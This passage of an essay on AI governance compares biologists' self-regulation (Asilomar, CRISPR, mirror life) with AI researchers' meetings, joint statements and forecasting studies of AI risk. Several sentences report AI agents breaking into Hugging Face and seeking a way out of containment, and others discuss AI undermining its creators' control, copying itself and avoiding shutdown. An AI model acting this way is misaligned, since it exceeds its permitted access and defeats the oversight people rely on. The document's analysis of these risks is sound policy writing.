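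The participants also agreed that nobody should yet do certain experiments, including copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make a harmful product.

Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, championed the most original idea, biological containment, which meant crippling the bacteria so that they would die if they escaped. One group of specialists stayed up late and had a design for a safer virus by morning. Scientists who disliked the restrictions could respond by developing safer organisms, which would let them work in less elaborate laboratories. The rules were to start strict and loosen as evidence came in.

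The statement was not binding by itself, but the day after the conference ended, NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional version as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. According to Fredrickson, it did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978. The organisers had drafted a scheme for monitoring compliance, but they left it out of the published statement because the participants had not discussed it and it applied mainly to American institutions.

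### How well the rules held

Grace found that scientists universally observed the pause and widely followed the guidelines. Companies also followed the guidelines, though they did not have to. The feared hazards, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer, turned out to be almost non-existent. By 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health.

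The participants had not said that a disaster was likely, so the lack of one does not make their caution foolish. But it also does not show whether the rules would have worked against a real danger. The crippled *E. coli* proved hardier than its designers believed. Grace adds that the value of partial containment depends on how dangerous the organisms are. Suppose that organisms escape once a month on average and better procedures halve that rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, there will be half as many. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, the procedures would delay that by about a month on average.

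Grace also doubts that the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field if the evidence had been worrying but inconclusive. They badly wanted to continue their research and keep regulators out, and some thought it wrong in principle to restrict science. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will accept a short pause and expensive precautions, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept a long halt.

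### Whether AGI developers could do the same

In 1975 only a handful of laboratories could do the work. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that this made it possible to keep things "under control", and that a repeat is hard to imagine now that cheap tools have spread. Frontier AI is easier to control in this respect than modern biology, because few companies can afford the enormous computing power needed to train the most capable models. Even so, Meta and the Chinese developers did not join the September calls for a slowdown.

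Soviet scientists attended Asilomar during the Cold War, and one told the closing session that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Meanwhile, the Soviet government was building a secret biological weapons programme that the Asilomar rules could not constrain. When scientists call compliance universal, they mean compliance in open research. Such compliance would do little to reassure developers who worry about secret AI projects in other countries.

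Public money made the guidelines enforceable, because a university laboratory could hardly continue without its NIH grant. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so no single agency has that power over them. Whoever controls something else they need, such as advanced chips, data centres or permission to sell, might have similar power. Hassabis's proposed standards body would eventually use permission to sell. A funder may not be indispensable, though. The 1974 pause had no enforcement, and companies later obeyed guidelines that did not bind them. Grace attributes the companies' compliance to commercial incentives as well as social pressure, and notes that they had more money than universities to spend on safety. Liability law could give AI companies a similar incentive.

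Commerce was an obstacle in 1975, but a smaller one than it is for AGI. Cohen and Boyer had applied for a patent on their method the year before, as Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, treats commercialisation as one of the pivotal controversies of the 1970s, alongside public health. But no large company depended on the experiments that scientists had deferred, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell the systems whose development they have talked about slowing. Berg told Grace that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved, but in AGI those interests are already involved.

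Classification is the hardest part of the biologists' system to apply to AI. A biologist in 1975 could list the source of the DNA, the host and the volume of the culture before starting an experiment, and look up the precautions. An AI developer knows how much data and computing power will go into a model but often learns what the model can do only after training it. Developers can still grade models by their tested abilities, and in 2023 Anthropic adopted safety levels loosely modelled on those of biology. But the tests may miss something, and the grades come only after the model exists. Containment is also less dependable for software that can look for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026.

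### The questions that the scientists left out

Hurlbut, Saha and Jasanoff, who study the place of science in democratic politics, think Asilomar is a bad model even for biology. They argue in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) that the scientists narrowed the debate to the risks they knew best and so required everyone else to defer to them. The conference did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms, the ownership of patents or the effects on farmers, all of which later became part of the bitter disputes over genetically modified crops. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Hurlbut adds in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that such self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence in the short run but has ultimately bred distrust.

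Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, replies that those applications were still far off, and that a three-day meeting had to concentrate on whether the planned experiments were dangerous. He thinks the conference gained the public's trust because the scientists had raised the alarm about their own work, to their own disadvantage, and had let reporters watch. The debate that followed also helped prevent restrictive national laws.

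Berg's defence of the agenda is reasonable for a single meeting, but the participants did foresee some of the trouble. They wrote in their statement that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems. Yet American regulators later approved engineered crops with little further public debate, according to Hurlbut, Saha and Jasanoff. Trust also came slowly. Fredrickson describes about five years of hearings, draft bills and attempts to stop the research in court. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own ban and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

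The omission matters for AGI because preventing accidents is only one of the three meanings of benefit. Insulin from engineered bacteria was the first big medical success of recombinant DNA, yet 35 years later some Americans still could not afford it. Better containment would not have made it more affordable. Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar approach could settle disputes dominated by economic self-interest or by conflicting moral and religious values, both of which are common in disputes about AGI.

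### The 2025 anniversary meeting

The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, held at Asilomar in February 2025, tried to answer the critics. They brought together 300 people from 25 countries, according to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026). Clark lists regulators, social scientists, artists, entrepreneurs and 60 younger participants among them. This time the agenda included biological weapons, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and AI.

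In the three months after the meeting, participants drafted and revised 27 separate "entreaties" instead of a joint statement, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Each needed endorsement from at least 10% of attendees, or about 30 people. One condemns biological weapons, and another proposes ways to assess the risks of organisms meant for release.

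The entreaty on AI suggests tiered access to biological data, modeled on laboratory safety levels. Participants had discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers left out the sequences of viruses that infect people, but others could change the model freely, and within a month of publication a user had added such data back and posted the resulting model online.

The 10% threshold allows minority views onto the record, but as many as nine in ten participants may not support a given entreaty. In 1975 NIH could adopt a single document that almost everyone had voted for, whereas an agency wanting to act on the 2025 meeting would first have to choose among 27 entreaties. Some participants were frustrated that they had not got further, though the Rice bioengineer Joff Silberg called the meeting "the first leg of a relay race". The wider guest list did not satisfy everyone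 either. GMWatch, a site critical of genetic engineering, publicised a counter-statement by campaign groups and complained that an applicant had not been admitted.

### Gene-edited babies

Agreement among scientists protects people much less when a single laboratory can cause the harm. CRISPR, a method for altering DNA at chosen points, made gene editing cheap and precise enough for laboratories everywhere to use. In March 2015 Baltimore, Berg and others proposed a worldwide moratorium on changes to the human genome that children would inherit. That December an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour.

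In November 2018, just before the second summit, held in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. He had worked largely in secret, and several American scientists who knew of his plans did not make them public. The summits had set up no way to report such plans and no test of what counted as a societal consensus, and they had no power over his funding or his clinic. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

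The summits may have deterred other people, and the scientists in Hong Kong condemned He Jiankui at once. But the more laboratories that can edit an embryo, the more likely it is that one will. If 100 laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 63%. With five laboratories, it would be 5%. The high cost of training frontier models therefore helps make restraint possible by limiting the number of developers, as long as the cost stays high. Commercial investment can weaken a norm in biology too, and in 2025 American start-ups began raising funds for research on embryo editing.

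### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things mostly use only one. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but if somebody did, the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and it could spread with little to stop it.

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned of the danger of mirror cells, as CNRS Le journal reports in *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. They included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell herself. The group thought that such an organism was at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody try to create one and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Their warning came at a much earlier stage of research than that of the biologists of 1974, who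 were dealing with experiments already under way.

Agreement has since spread. Researchers discussed the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and the synthetic biologist John Glass said that year that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* but reports that preventing it is proving difficult. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions in the summer of 2026. In October, when Kommersant published *Опасность зеркальной жизни?* (2026), or "The danger of mirror life?", scientists were still urging one another not to build mirror bacteria.

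It is hard to decide which steps of the research to ban. Mirror-image molecules may make better medicines, but the skills needed to make them also bring researchers closer to building a mirror cell. A ban on the final step alone would let researchers come within easy reach of it, while a ban on earlier steps could deprive patients of useful drugs. The restraint has also been easy so far, because nobody has had to give up a mirror bacterium that they were able to build.

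Mirror life still meets more of the conditions of 1975 than AGI does. Few laboratories could attempt it, no company depends on it, and the forbidden object is easy to describe. Biologists can also hope to develop mirror-molecule medicines without making a mirror bacterium, whereas AI companies want AGI itself. A similar agreement in AI would have to rule out something developers could give up while keeping most of what they sell, such as AI systems that train their successors without human approval. A company that expects such systems to put it ahead of its competitors may refuse even that.

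## Meetings and joint statements of AI researchers

AI researchers held their first big meeting on the dangers of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a new American non-profit, brought together people from universities and AI companies, along with economists, lawyers and ethicists. Nobody there proposed pausing work on AI. Belfield recounts in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) that the meeting led to a list of research questions and an open letter in favour of safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people eventually signed.

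The most definite result was money for a field that had had almost no academic funding. Elon Musk, who took part, gave the institute $10 million within days, and that July the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects. Belfield also lists organisations that started over the next three years, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI. The meeting may have encouraged some of their founders, but that is hard to show. Musk co-founded OpenAI partly as a counterweight to Google, so people who worried about AI also added a competitor to the race.

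### The Asilomar principles of 2017

The institute held its next conference at Asilomar in January 2017 and invited well over 100 people for two and a half days. The organisers collected proposals from earlier reports, small groups reworked them, and the conference kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. That left 23 principles on research, ethics and long-term risks, which several thousand AI researchers signed.

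The 90% rule produced near-unanimity on the Asilomar AI principles but left them imprecise. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis and Musk both signed, but the text does not define cutting corners or provide for anyone to check for it. More than a dozen other groups later published their own principles, and California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar list in 2018, in a resolution that created no duties. The biologists' statement of 1975 became a condition of federal grants within about a year, but no agency made the AI principles a condition of its grants.

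Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the institute copied the worst features of the biologists' model. It invited the participants, many of whom stood to profit from AI. Well-known critics such as Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini neither attended nor signed. Blue and Hogan think this led the agenda to favour speculative dangers to future generations over present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. They also find the principles vague. For example, one protects the data people generate but not the data companies collect about them.

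Some of this criticism is unfair. The principles also cover privacy, the use of AI in courts and the sharing of wealth, and the institute put the talks online. Blue and Hogan think the text assumes that superintelligence is coming, but the relevant principle is only that, without a consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. The dangers also look less remote than they did in 2024. Another principle is that AI that improves itself should be strictly controlled, and the frontier developers now think such AI may be close.

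The complaint about invitations is harder to answer. People who had studied discrimination by existing software might have pressed for commitments that outsiders could test, and the companies might then have been slower to sign.

In March 2023, the institute published a letter calling on developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. Musk signed it and announced his own new AI company that July. Few of the signatories could have halted a training run, whereas the biologists' letter of 1974 had needed only a handful of names because they belonged to people who would otherwise have done the experiments.

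### The Foresight Institute's meeting of 2019

In June 2019 the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, held a smaller, one-day meeting in San Francisco, where 53 people discussed cooperation over AGI under the Chatham House Rule. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, lists three participants from DeepMind, one from Google Brain and one from OpenAI. Most of the others worked for policy institutes, charities and start-ups. The list includes nobody from a Chinese AI company, although coordination with China was the first topic.

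Each session ended with "next steps", most of them things to explore, and the participants did not negotiate a joint statement. One of these steps was that the Partnership on AI might look into a service that would search research for unintended consequences, and into making a section on such consequences a norm for publications. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, but other researchers had proposed this before the Foresight meeting, and NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist a year later.

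A suggestion with a clearer follow-up came from Brian Tse, then at Oxford. He noted that Chinese and foreign organisations had no mechanism for working together on reducing AI risk, and proposed an initiative to improve such partnerships. He later founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that does this work. Tse was already working on the subject and might have founded it anyway.

### Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

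The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought senior scientists from China and the West together since October 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, supports the series.

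The scientists first discuss technical risks and possible rules among themselves. They write up the results as a statement, publish it in English and Chinese, and then present it to officials or company executives. Each participant signs as an individual, so anyone whose name matters can refuse to sign unless the text is changed.

Two published versions of the Venice statement set different targets for funding independent safety research. In the version that Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, this funding should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), it should grow to "a significant fraction" of that spending. Anyone could check whether governments and companies had met the first target, but they could claim to have met the second while spending far less.

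| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, independent audits, and a third of developers' research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" against AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body for national AI safety authorities, a convincing case for safety before release of the most capable models, and research on verification |
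| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |

The last meeting on the organisers' list was in Shanghai. The organisers say Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the Beijing red lines. But in September 2026 Amodei was still proposing a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses as the easiest agreement for governments to reach, so governments had evidently not adopted the longer Beijing list.

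AI systems had meanwhile begun to cross the red lines. The signatories in Shanghai warned that some systems already had the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control, and a year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Because no government had set a penalty for crossing the lines, OpenAI could decide for itself how to respond.

It is also hard to trace any company's conduct to these statements. Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement. Two months later, Zhipu and fifteen other companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, including the risks they would consider intolerable. But Anthropic had published a framework of this kind before the first dialogue, and the Venice statement describes its proposals as building on such commitments.

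The signatories in Venice also wanted governments to require audits by outsiders with access to a developer's staff, systems and records. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR similar access in October 2026, after a summer of alarming incidents. Those incidents probably influenced the decision more than the two-year-old statement did.

The strongest evidence of the statements' influence comes from China. The Venice statement urged governments to fund AI safety institutes properly. Five months later, a group that included two signatories, Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. China may have wanted such a body anyway, but some of the people who made the request were in a position to carry it out.

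Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. He credits Pugwash with influencing several arms treaties. The earliest, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, came six years after the first conference. A similar delay for AI would run past many of the forecast dates for AGI. Governments could also detect most nuclear tests from a distance, whereas methods for checking on another country's AI training are still immature. Researchers agree more easily on what to study, as they did in the Singapore Consensus of 2025, than on limits that nobody can verify.

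Gardels puts his hope in "disinterested" scientists, but not all the signatories in Venice fit that description. They included Zhipu's chief scientist and a researcher at Anthropic.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading American developers published a joint statement. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The count soon rose to 1,171, and Willison found 1,324 a few days later.

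*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement, says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that society may need a way to buy time if progress then outruns people's ability to control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the statement asks the US government to back an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

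The signers do not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks this restraint and the choice of "pace" over "pause" allowed people who do not think a slowdown is needed now to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence could wipe out humanity, accused the drafters of "softpedaling". In a response Mowshowitz quotes, Soares wanted them to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that wording but thought it would have lost many signatures.

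Many signatories were unusually senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the first evening in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The percentages are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. He found Musk's company conspicuously missing.

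OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). On the day the statement appeared, Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that widely available "personal superintelligence" would guard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In September he opposed a coordinated slowdown, even though Meta's chief scientist had signed the statement.

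The endorsements are weaker evidence than they appear that the companies changed their minds. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, as Axios reported. Neither company had to give up anything immediately.

President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown in September, after Amodei and other company heads had taken it up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, as quoted in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). An order he had signed in June let developers decide whether the government should review their new models.

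The statement had more effect on the debate outside the White House. Amodei gave his September essay nearly the same title, and the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the subject at talks that month. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting, because of concern about catastrophic risks. That concern had several causes, including the break-ins, and the statement was at most one of them.

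### What signatures can and cannot do

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge can make a company only somewhat more confident that its rivals would join a slowdown, because those rivals may not do what the employees who signed it want.

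Signatures can also protect officials who want to act, though such protection is of little use to a president who does not. A reader who sometimes speaks to policymakers commented under Mowshowitz's post that officials know they cannot judge the subject themselves, and that credible public signals give them "cover" for a wider range of actions. For example, a senator who proposes talks with China can point out that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta want the same thing.

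Another reader objected that employees' letters work when they pressure management, and doubted that this one would change government policy. The record mostly supports this. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees, some 3.5% of its parent company's workforce, protested Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. The share was close to OpenAI's in 2026, but the Google protesters asked their own employer for one specific thing, which it could grant alone and at little cost.

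Belfield attributes such successes partly to the scarcity of AI specialists, who can hurt a company by leaving. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. "Pacing the Frontier" contains no threat by its signatories to stop work if the government refuses.

The gains from a successful protest may not last. After employees protested Project Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Mowshowitz expects employees to lose leverage over time, which seems likely if AI takes over more of their work.

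### Invitations, jobs and visas

Organisers limit who takes part partly because thirty people who trust one another can agree on a text in two days, which a thousand strangers probably could not do. But the people left out have little reason to feel bound by the result. "Pacing the Frontier" was open to far more people than the dialogues, yet the companies with the most signatories are all American-owned, and a pace that only those companies accepted would not reassure people who worry about China.

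Some people who agree with a statement are afraid to sign it. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks, and six of them withheld their names. Until shortly before the letter, OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it or risk losing their shares. Blue and Hogan also point to Google's dismissal of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from its AI ethics team, although Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Foreign employees face a greater risk, because someone in the United States on an H-1B work visa who loses a job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave.

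"Pacing the Frontier" was much safer to sign, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, because senior managers had signed and both companies approved. It is therefore a poor test of whether employees would publicly oppose their employer. About 96% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not signed by the first evening, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed with it, had not heard of it or feared the consequences of signing.

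Nearly all the signatories went on building AI. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they "don't want a pause". Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder. The signatories could keep building AI without hypocrisy, since someone who wants everyone to slow down may sensibly refuse to slow down first.

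Resigning does not necessarily slow AI development either. Jan Leike attended the Foresight meeting in 2019 as a DeepMind researcher and later helped lead an OpenAI team on controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put new products ahead of safety. OpenAI disbanded the team and kept developing AI. Leike joined Anthropic, and in 2026 he signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an employee there.

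## What happens when AI specialists and outsiders argue their disagreements through

Joint statements attract people who already agree, but a forum on AGI also has to deal with people who disagree. Its organisers usually assume that discussion will bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose 2026 panel gave the most distant dates for AGI, has tested this assumption twice. It paid people with opposing views to argue and compared their estimates before and after.

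### The 2022 tournament

The first test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists, some in AI and others in biological, nuclear or climate risks. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations good enough to change other people's minds. Participants made their first forecasts alone. They later joined teams that mixed specialists with superforecasters, where they argued in online comment threads and revised their estimates. Each team wrote up its main arguments for higher and lower estimates.

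The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes for accuracy, so it rewarded persuasive written arguments and skill at predicting other participants' forecasts. It was testing whether that skill might be a sign of good long-range judgement. Participants who predicted others well tended to give lower estimates of risk. That may mean little, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

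At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Avital Morris, who worked on the project, writes that the institute had expected the two groups to converge, but they disagreed about AI extinction nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. They were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

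The tournament was a flawed test of discussion. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the specialists had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk unusually seriously. Former participants complained of hasty notes, anonymous teammates and replies that took more than a week. One recalled many conversations that changed both people's minds, but perhaps none in a comment thread.

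The numbers may also be unreliable. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were roughly a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had checked.

### Eight weeks between the worried and the sceptical

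The institute ran a second project in April and May 2023 to find out whether more time and better conversation would help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

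The sceptics read the main arguments for AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median worried participant spent 31. At the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments much as that side did.

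The gap between AI specialists and outsiders barely changed. The table shows the median answers. An existential catastrophe means extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Severe harm also includes the loss of half the population or a steep fall in well-being.

| Question | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 25% | 0.10% |
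| The same, final estimate | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World economy grows by over 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |

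Even the drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and they gave similar odds, 40% and 30%, of severe harm within a thousand years. They disagreed about how soon that harm would come. The sceptics thought that AI would take a long time to spread through the economy and to master physical work, that killing everyone is hard, and that society would respond to early signs of danger. They reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents.

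Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. They and the institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, the testing group that now works inside Anthropic, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

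Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a worried participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If the testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, widening the gap between them. If the testers found nothing, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing it. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so on average they could expect the answer to close about one point of their 22.7-point gap.

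Of the questions due to be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If several well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median worried participant would lower their own estimate to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change theirs.

This was a hard test because the institute had chosen participants who disagreed strongly, but they also had far more time and help than anyone gets at a two-day conference. With 22 participants, many of the more detailed results could be due to chance.

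### How the forecasts have fared

Both sides underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected AI to first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. AI reached that level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

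The specialists were less wrong about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered weapons and climate technology. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so a government could not use these track records to decide whose extinction estimate to believe.

Experts also disagree among themselves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts of the institute's later panel to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. A forum that invites only two or three experts could easily hear an unrepresentative view.

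Superforecasters have been changing their minds faster than the experts. The 2026 panel repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap in nine months. Superforecasters now also expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

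The panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, so the group differs from the AI specialists of 2022. Still, superforecasters seem to have learned more from watching AI improve than from months of argument with people who had predicted it. Forecasters who agree about how fast AI will improve can also still disagree about how dangerous it is. On the 2026 panel, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, a larger share than among the experts.

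The 2023 project helps explain why AI's recent achievements have not settled that argument. One of its questions was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't, and the worried group would be slightly less worried if it did. Sceptics said they would take more notice of AI that behaved dangerously. OpenAI's agents did so in the summer of 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, but a break-in alone doesn't show that AI can copy itself and avoid being switched off. Even a finding that AI could do these things would have raised the median sceptic's estimate only to 1%.

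### Agreement on what developers should do

While the worried and the sceptical were arguing, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Britain, asked experts what companies building AGI should do and found much more agreement. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the survey. Of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 (55.4%) responded. They rated up to 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

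The average rating was 1.39. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed that companies should adopt a given practice and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, audits by outsiders and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. People who worked at the AI companies gave the highest ratings, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 at universities.

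Support was weakest for practices that involve rival companies. Telling other developers about a powerful model before releasing it averaged 0.4 and was the only practice without majority support, with about 42% of respondents in favour. Having companies scrutinise one another's work averaged 0.7. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability averaged 0.6 and drew the most open disagreement, at 16.2%. A coordinated slowdown would need some form of all three practices.

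The survey probably overstates the consensus. Schuett and colleagues chose the experts themselves and took some of the statements from what companies already did or planned to do. Respondents typically spent 11 minutes on the whole list. Experts can easily agree that a company should assess risks when the statement doesn't specify how bad the result must be before the company withholds the model.

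Even so, people can want the same precautions while disagreeing widely about the risk. When the 2022 tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various disasters, both specialists and superforecasters gave the largest share to preventing AI disasters. One of the sceptics in 2023 thought a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance.

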